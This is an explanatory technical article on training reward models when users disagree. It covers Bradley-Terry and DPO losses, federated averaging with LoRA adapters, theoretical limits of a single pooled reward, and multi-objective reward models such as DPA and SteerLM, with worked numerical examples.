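# Reward models for users who disagree: centralised and federated approaches

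## Reward models, disagreeing users and federated training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people will like the response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot's language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

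Most reward models give a response the same score whoever the user is. This causes problems when users disagree about how long, technical or playful an answer should be, or whether the chatbot should have refused. Researchers have tried two broad approaches. The centralised approach gathers everyone's preference data on one server and builds a model there that can serve several tastes. Federated learning leaves the data with the users and sends only model updates to a server. Both start from the same method of turning human choices into a score.

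### From preference pairs to a policy

The standard recipe took its familiar form in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Second, they ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one, so nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. Third, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model, called the policy in this step, to earn high rewards from the reward model.

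The reward model was a version of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

A preference pair contains no target number: nobody tells the reward model that a response deserves 3.7. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the missing link. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B, given prompt $x$, depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

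$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The gap $m$ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks A, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

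$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the chosen response one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. And the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on a prompt and a response but not on a person. Two people who judge the same pair are, as far as the formula goes, two draws from one source.

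Training the policy then means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the policy would drift into text unlike anything the contractors judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

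A popular shortcut skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, that term cancels, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

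$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs as if it were a classifier. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also ignores which person expressed each preference.

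### Three ways in which users differ

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors' opinions were fairly close, with pairs of contractors agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the public's preferences.

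Users differ in what they ask, how much data they produce, and which response they would choose. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes user $i$'s data by a distribution over inputs, $P_i(x)$, and a distribution of labels given the input, $P_i(y \mid x)$. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the user's choice between them.

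Suppose one user asks about code and another about poems, and each would accept the other's judgments. Then $P_i(x)$ varies while $P(y \mid x)$ is the same for both, and one sufficiently flexible reward model can satisfy them. If one user contributes 5,000 pairs and the other 50, the first will affect the average loss more, and the model may do poorly on the second user's kind of prompt. More data or a different weighting can in principle fix this, because the users' targets are still compatible.

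When users give opposite labels to the same pair, $P_i(y \mid x)$ itself changes from user to user, which is called preference heterogeneity. If one user prefers A and another prefers B, a single margin $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ would have to be positive and negative at once. The survey concludes that one shared model may be appropriate when only the inputs differ, while opposite labels may make some form of personalisation essential.

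Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer the longer of two answers. Ordinary training reaches its lowest loss where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which matches the split among users exactly. But the policy has to produce an answer, and the solution that Rafailov and colleagues used multiplies the odds of the longer one by $e^{m/\beta}$, or about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$. The policy therefore almost never gives the other 30 users what they want. Proofs published in 2024 and 2025 established the general point rigorously.

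*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously released only combined labels. Annotators took opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In samples read by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones; errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Reward models trained on majority labels scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one such model, which predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when some strongly favoured one response and some the other.

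Some contradictions, however, arise because individuals are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone has a true preference and reports it with a fixed probability, that figure implies a probability of 80%. Two people with identical tastes would then contradict each other 32% of the time, which is more than the 27% disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors. The sample is tiny and people were least consistent about pairs they found nearly equal, so the number deserves little weight by itself. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also finds inconsistency, with more data. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the closely similar items they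 had rated.

Raw disagreement rates overstate how much users' preferences differ, probably by a lot, though the causes Zhang and colleagues found make too much sense for all the disagreement to be noise. A single contrary label is poor evidence that a user has different tastes, so any method that serves users separately needs several labels from each user or a way to use evidence from similar users.

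### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train keyboard and photo models on data that people would not care to upload, such as everything they type. Each participant is a client: a phone, a person or an institution. A server coordinates the clients but never receives their data. The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats one round many times:

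1. The server picks some of the clients and broadcasts the current model to them.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each client returns the changed model and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting client $k$ by its share $n_k/n$ of the examples, and the result is the starting point of the next round.

Take a toy reward model with one parameter, $w$. It gives a detailed response the score $w$ and a brief one the score 0. Anna holds 30 preference pairs and chose the detailed response every time. Ben holds 10 and always chose the brief one. The server broadcasts $w = 0$, which predicts even odds. Both clients take two gradient steps on the Bradley-Terry loss with a learning rate of 1. Anna's copy moves to 0.50 and then to 0.88; Ben's moves to −0.50 and then to −0.88. The server computes

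$$w = \tfrac{30}{40}(0.88) + \tfrac{10}{40}(-0.88) = 0.44$$

and the shared model now gives a 61% chance that a user prefers detail. It is right about all of Anna's pairs and wrong about all of Ben's. A second round takes $w$ to 0.69. Had the two held equally many pairs, their changes would have cancelled exactly and $w$ would have stayed at 0.

The server has seen none of the 40 pairs, yet Ben is no better off than he would be under centralised training. This follows from the objective that McMahan and colleagues wrote down. The sum of each client's average loss, weighted by $n_k/n$, equals the average loss over the pooled data. FedAvg changes where the data are stored but does not, by itself, change whose preferences the reward model favours.

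A further stage, local adaptation, helps Ben. Each client fine-tunes the shared model on its own data and keeps the result. Two more steps on his ten pairs take Ben's copy from 0.44 to −0.63, and it now gets all ten right. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, train reward models this way, with many federated rounds followed by a short period of fine-tuning on each client without further communication. In the toy model, Ben's ten pairs would have been enough without the shared model, but a real reward model must first learn to tell a detailed answer from a brief one across thousands of topics, which ten pairs cannot teach it. Anna's data can help with that, even though she and Ben have opposite preferences.

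Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may not produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network. In each round of FedAvg, all the selected clients start from the same model, which the server has just sent them. Taking more local steps reduces communication but lets the clients' copies drift further apart before the server averages them.

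### Low-rank adapters

Phones can't pass whole language models back and forth every round. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the exchange manageable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each large weight matrix $W_0$ of a pretrained model and learn only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

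The rank $r$ is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, while its correction at rank 8 has about 65,500. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's attention matrices, at rank 4, which reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

In federated training, every client already holds $W_0$, so the clients and server exchange only the adapters. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, Franklin (2026) counted about 9 megabytes per client in each direction for a full adapter on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The whole model at the same precision would take about 4.4 gigabytes. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at no more than 1 megabyte per second. At that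 rate, the adapter would take about nine seconds to upload and the whole model more than an hour.

Adapters bring a complication of their own. The simplest procedure applies FedAvg to the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, but as *PreLort* (2026) sets out, the product of two averages is not the average of the products:

$$\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} B_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} A_k\Big) \;\neq\; \sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} B_k A_k$$

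If the matrices were single numbers, one client could return $B = A = 1$ and another $B = A = -1$. Both corrections are $BA = 1$, but the averaged factors are both 0, and so is their product. Clients that start each round from the same factors will rarely end up so far apart, but the error can grow with the number of local steps, according to *CFLoRA* (2026), and with the differences between clients, according to Franklin. Users who disagree are therefore a hard case for averaging the factors separately. One fix is to freeze $A$ for all clients and train only $B$, which makes the average exact but reduces what the adapter can learn.

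### Change the model or change the training

Most research on disagreeing users has kept the data in one place and changed the model or its objective. Some methods give the reward model several output scores and weight them for each user. Others train for the worst-served group, infer a short description of each user, or learn a router that selects which of several reward models to use for a given request. In the doctoral dissertation *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) objects that most of this work assumes central access to preference data, which privacy constraints often rule out. In the later paper, Kim and colleagues extend the objection to all of these approaches.

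The alternative is federated training, which leaves the pairs with the users. Replacing the centralised methods with it makes sense only if those methods really depend on pooled personal data, and if federated training can serve users who disagree about as well without excessive overhead. The algorithms alone don't establish either condition. For example, worst-group training sets its weights from each group's loss, which clients could in principle compute and report without uploading any pairs.

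Where the data are stored also does not determine how many different preferences a system can serve. Plain FedAvg keeps data local but produces one shared model, while a central server that holds everyone's preference pairs can fine-tune a separate copy for each user. If a personalised federated model beats a single centralised one, the advantage may therefore come entirely from the personalisation.

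## Why one average reward fails some users (2024–2025)

Suppose 70% of users prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.2. If nobody records who gave which label, a random label favours A with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

A reward model trained on these labels reaches its lowest loss at a margin of $\ln(0.69/0.31) \approx 0.80$. The majority's margin is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ and the minority's is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. The fitted margin is therefore too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this. The average of the two groups' margins, weighted by group size, is 1.12. The fitted margin differs from this average because training averages probabilities, and the logistic function that turns margins into probabilities is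 nonlinear.

### Three responses that no single reward fits

One reward can at least reproduce the pooled rate with two responses, but it can fail to do even that with three. For example, two equally large groups might compare responses A, B and C. One group has rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other is indifferent, with a reward of 0 for each.

| Comparison | First group's margin | Indifferent group's margin | Pooled rate | Pooled log-odds |
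|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0 | 69% | 0.80 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 69% | 0.80 |
| A over C | 4 | 0 | 74% | 1.05 |

Under a single reward, the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. That sum is 1.60, which implies that users choose A over C 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. The true rate is lower because the first group already picks the better response 88% of the time at a margin of 2, so doubling the margin adds only ten points, and the indifferent group still picks each response half the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best single reward spaces the responses 0.63 apart. It then predicts 65% for A over B and for B over C, where the true rate is 69%, and 78% for A over C, where the true rate is 74%.

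A mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow the model itself. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this with cycles. Under any Bradley-Terry model, three independent comparisons are as likely to produce the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" as the reverse cycle, but in the example the two probabilities are 0.123 and 0.071. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pooled labels can break that condition even if every user satisfies it.

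### How far the pooled reward is from a group's own

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower limit on the distance between the pooled reward and the reward that fits one group. Their result needs some notation:

- $\eta(u)$ is the share of the labels that come from group $u$.
- $p_u^*$ gives the probabilities with which group $u$ prefers one response to another, and $p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u^*$ is the pooled version.
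- $\psi(y,x)$ is a vector of features of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with length at most $D$.
- The reward is linear in these features, $r_\phi(y,x) = \langle \phi, \psi(y,x) \rangle$. The weights $\phi_u^*$ fit group $u$ and the weights $\phi^*$ fit the pool.
- $\mathrm{TV}(p_i^*, p_j^*)$ is the total variation distance between two groups. For one pair of responses, it is simply the difference between their probabilities of preferring A.

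Lemma 1 then states that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u^*, p_j^*) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k^*, p_j^*) > 0$$

where $j$ is some other group that serves as a point of comparison. The proof first shows that group $u$'s probabilities differ from the pooled ones by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes a predicted probability by at most $4Dd$, so a gap in probabilities implies a gap in weights.

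The lemma applies only to groups for which $\epsilon$ is positive. With two groups that differ, this is always true, because $j$ is the other group, its distance from itself is zero, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the two. With more groups, it is true only for a group that is farther from some group $j$ than all the others are. Suppose three groups of equal size prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The lemma covers the groups at 0.9 and 0.1. It correctly excludes the middle group, which gets exactly the reward it wants because the pooled rate is also 0.5.

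In the 70/30 example, $\epsilon = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, then $D = 1$, and the lemma implies that the pooled reward is at least 0.12 from the minority's and at least 0.05 from the majority's. The actual distances are 2.19 and 1.40, so the bounds are correct but very loose. The lemma also assumes that some $\phi^*$ reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly, which is not always possible, as the three-response example shows.

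Theorem 1 carries the mismatch over to the policy. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual training objective with group $u$'s own reward: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL term. The alignment gap is the difference in $F_u$ between $\pi_u^*$, the best policy for that group, and $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$, the best policy for the pooled reward:

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon^2 (1-\eta(u))^2}{D^2}$$

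The matrix $\Psi$ stacks the feature vectors, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi$, which is zero if some features are redundant. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability a policy may give to any response. The published theorem has $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ without the squares, but its proof squares the bound from Lemma 1.

This bound is almost useless numerically, because any particular long response has a tiny probability, which makes $L_\pi$ enormous. The proof also has a gap because it drops the policies' normalising constants, and adding the same amount to every reward can change $\phi$ without changing the policy. The conclusion still holds, because the formula for the best policy that Rafailov and colleagues used gives an alignment gap of exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_u^*)$, which is positive whenever the two policies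 differ. If the starting model in the 70/30 example picks A and B equally often, the minority's gap is 0.56 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 1.39, nearly the whole difference in reward between the minority's preferred response and the other one.

Both results compare the shared model with one made for a single group. If two groups have different best policies, any shared policy falls short for at least one of them, however developers train it. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that one policy can be best for everyone, but it is not evidence that training a shared policy differently would work better.

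### Sentiment, brevity and the size of the minority

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the standard procedure on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the preference data and chose whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive, while a simulated minority supplied the other 20% and chose the shorter text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on reviews, trained one reward model on both groups' labels and optimised GPT-2 against it. The resulting policy wrote very positive reviews but did not reflect the minority's preference for shorter text.

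This is weaker evidence of impossibility than it looks. The majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review would have pleased both. A policy that Chakraborty and colleagues trained for the worse-off group wrote such reviews. The failure came from how two compatible preferences were weighted, whereas the users in the 70/30 example want opposite things.

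The larger test is closer to real conflict. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users, one that wanted answers a primary-school pupil could understand and one that wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The table below shows how accurately a single reward model predicted their choices. The last column weights the two groups by size.

| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted by size |
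|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority falls below chance once the majority is twice as large. But weighted accuracy is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tested the model on a representative sample of users could miss the problem.

### What knowing the group is worth

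Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, measure the failure by the loss of the reward model instead of its parameters. They assume $K$ hidden groups, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model and supplies at least a share $\rho > 0$ of the labels for every prompt. With $p_k^*$ for group $k$'s probability of preferring one response to the other, their Theorem 3.2 states that any single reward $r$ has a cross-entropy loss of at least

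$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[p_k^*]\big)\Big] + H$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ over pairs of responses from the policy $\pi$. The variance is taken across groups, which are weighted equally. $H$ is the uncertainty that remains in a label once the group is known, because people aren't perfectly consistent. The variance term is therefore the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows which group each label came from.

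For the single pair in the 70/30 example, $H$ is 0.378. The variance of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.1225, and with $\rho = 0.3$ and $K = 2$ the extra term is 0.147. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is therefore 0.525, and the best single reward has a loss of 0.619.

However, the formula averages over pairs of responses before it compares the groups, which can hide their disagreement. If both responses are independent draws from one policy, in random order, every group prefers the first response exactly half the time on average, so the variance is zero however strongly the groups disagree about particular pairs. This is easy to fix because the same proof works for each pair separately. Applying it that way puts the variance inside the average over pairs and keeps the disagreement in the bound.

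Replacing the single reward with a mixture of both groups' true rewards barely improves predictions when a user's group is unknown. For one isolated pair, the mixture predicts $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, the same as the average reward, so its loss is also 0.619. A mixture can fit a set like A, B and C slightly better, but in that example the single reward's misfit adds only 0.0035 to the average loss, while not knowing the group adds 0.12.

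Developers need evidence about the user to benefit from the mixture. Context can provide it, such as an instruction to keep answers simple. But the prompt alone gives the mixture no advantage on an isolated pair, because an ordinary reward model receives it too. Repeated labels from one user also help. If a user in the 70/30 example picks B once, the chance that they belong to the minority rises from 30% to 77%, and the predicted chance that they pick A on a similar pair falls from 69% to 36%. If they pick A instead, the predicted chance that they pick A again on a similar pair rises from 69% to 84%.

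Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels alone cannot show why users disagree. An even split between A and B could come from users who all choose at random, from a population in which half always want A and half always want B, or from users who have no preference but must give an answer. Developers should average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask further questions or allow a "no preference" answer in the third. Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. In the 70/30 example, two randomly chosen users contradict each other 43% of the time, and one user asked twice contradicts themselves 22% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these rates depends only on lasting disagreement, provided that a person's repeated answers are independent given their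 tastes. People who remember their first answer would break that assumption and look more consistent than they are.

### Votes without strengths

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as a person's identity. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives.

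Preference votes don't measure how much each user has at stake. In one example, a chatbot helps school pupils apply to American colleges, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to penalise mentions of it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer pupils of information on how to pay for college. Preference learning ranks responses by their average value to users if hidden context, such as family income, adds the same kind of noise to every response, but in this example the effect is concentrated on one topic.

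Borda counts also depend on which other responses are in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons while keeping people's opinions fixed. This could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators judged half of its response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers had their model output a mean and a variance for each response, and computed the share of the variation in scores that the text explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. An ordinary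 reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

The hidden variable in this test was an instruction to annotators, which the developers could easily have recorded. Differences between users are harder to record and may show up less clearly.

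### What the labels would have to include

If one policy must serve everyone, a natural aim is to maximise the average reward across users. Shirali and colleagues defend this aim by pointing out that adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices but can change which group looks worst off. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary constants. This counts against maximising the reward of the worst-off group, as *MaxMin-RLHF* proposes.

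Anonymous labels don't determine the average reward either. Suppose 90% of users give a plain answer a reward of 0.5 and a risqué one a reward of 1, while the other 10% find the risqué answer offensive and give it −10 against 0.5 for the plain one. The plain answer has the higher average, 0.5 against −0.1, but 56% of the labels favour the risqué one. If everyone instead mildly preferred the risqué answer, choosing it with probability 0.56, the labels would be identical but the risqué answer would have the higher average. No algorithm could use these labels to tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for users who always choose the response they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any preference model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly concludes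 from other work on unobserved groups that developers need richer feedback than choices between two responses.

The amount of extra information needed depends on the goal. Shirali and colleagues can improve DPO approximately by knowing only which pairs of labels came from the same person. They use many such pairs to estimate how much rewards vary between users, then correct the DPO loss accordingly. This doesn't require names or demographic data, but someone must link each person's answers.

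To learn the best average policy exactly, given enough data, Shirali and colleagues collect a label from every type of user on every pair and use a loss that counts only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose the two groups from the 70/30 example were equally large, and one member of each judged every pair. Both would pick A 18% of the time, and both would pick B 8% of the time. The log-odds among these unanimous cases are $\ln(18/8) \approx 0.81$, which is the sum of the groups' margins, 2.20 and −1.39, and so twice the average margin. The method discards the other 74% of comparisons, on which the groups differ. They prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly in this way must discard the disagreements.

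They tested the loss on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using relabelled HH-RLHF data and three simulated types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, and one trained on unanimous labels ranked 93.9% in that order. For policies trained with DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Ordinary training on anonymous labels therefore came fairly close to the average here. But the test does not measure how well either model served each type of user, and a more accurate average does little for a user who wants short answers.

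Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the waste, because every label helps train the model for its annotator's type. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the models' scores afterwards if the goal is a single policy. Separate models need extra training and storage for each type, and the developers have to know or work out which type each annotator belongs to.

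## Several reward scores weighted by the user (2023–2024)

Multi-objective reward models give each response several scores, for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and users decide how much each attribute counts. Because the scores describe responses rather than people, there is no need to sort annotators into types.

### One network, several scores

A multi-objective reward model has $k$ outputs, called reward heads, one per attribute, instead of a single one. It learns from ratings instead of preference pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 American annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and published 37,120 rated responses. Training minimises the squared error

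$$\min_{\tilde r}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $r(x,y)$ lists the $k$ ratings that annotators gave response $y$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ lists the model's predictions.

Ratings keep information that preference pairs lose. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same preference pair as ratings of 3 and 2. But the scores are the same for every user. The model assumes that people agree on how helpful and how wordy a response is and differ only in how much they care about each quality.

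### A preference as a direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, introduced Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which represents a user's preference by a vector of weights $v$ and scores a response by

$$R(x,v,y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Adding up objectives with fixed weights is called linear scalarisation. The weight vector has length 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change any ranking. Weights can be negative, so a user can penalise an attribute as well as reward it.

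Suppose a user chooses $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ for helpfulness and verbosity.

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward at (0.8, −0.6) | Reward at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 60 | 56 − 36 = 20 | 70 |
| Short | 60 | 30 | 48 − 18 = 30 | 60 |

The short response scores higher for this user, although it is 10 points less helpful. The user would give up 0.75 points of helpfulness to remove one point of verbosity, so being 30 points less verbose makes up for a loss of up to 22.5 points of helpfulness. A user with $v = (1, 0)$ ignores length and prefers the long response. The two responses tie at about $v = (0.95, -0.32)$.

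The policy has to learn what these numbers mean. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, as follows:

1. They trained a reward model with ten heads, five for HelpSteer's attributes and five for those of UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with responses that GPT-4 had rated. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 100.
2. For each prompt, they drew five random directions $v$, wrote each into the system prompt as numbers, and had the current policy generate 16 responses per direction.
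3. They kept the response with the highest $v \cdot \tilde r$ and discarded the other 15, a procedure known as rejection sampling.
4. They fine-tuned the policy to produce the kept responses, with $v$ still in the prompt. The policy thus learns which kind of response wins under which weights.

They ran four iterations of steps 2 to 4, at about 60 GPU-hours each. In the first, no policy could yet follow $v$, so they sampled instead from a model trained with an older method, SteerLM. The directions ranged from rewarding only helpfulness to penalising verbosity as strongly as helpfulness was rewarded. The researchers saw no need to reward verbosity because more helpful responses already tended to be longer.

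One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs. On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA's curve dominated ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and SteerLM after one iteration, and each further iteration improved it.

However, the reward model that scored these results had also selected the training responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a more independent test, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with reference answers. DPA beat SteerLM on this test but was only competitive with DPO, and Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo reward different qualities. The experiments are good evidence that a few numbers in a prompt can control the trade-off between helpfulness and length, but weaker evidence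 that users would be happier, because no human users took part.

### Target scores instead of weights

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets users request responses with particular attribute scores. Developers train a model to predict these scores, use it to label a large collection of responses, and fine-tune the policy to reproduce each response given the prompt and the response's scores. They can then sample good responses from the policy and train on those too. The user supplies a list of target scores. NVIDIA's tutorial sets twelve, including quality at 4 and toxicity and humour at 0. In the HelpSteer experiments, raising the verbosity target increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity target had much less effect, moving the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

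Wang, Lin and colleagues object that a user may request target scores that no response can achieve, such as maximum helpfulness and almost no words for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The policy has never seen such a response, so its behaviour is unpredictable. DPA avoids this because some available response always has the highest weighted score. NVIDIA's later SteerLM 2.0 trains the policy to match requested scores more closely, but it still can't match scores that no response can achieve.

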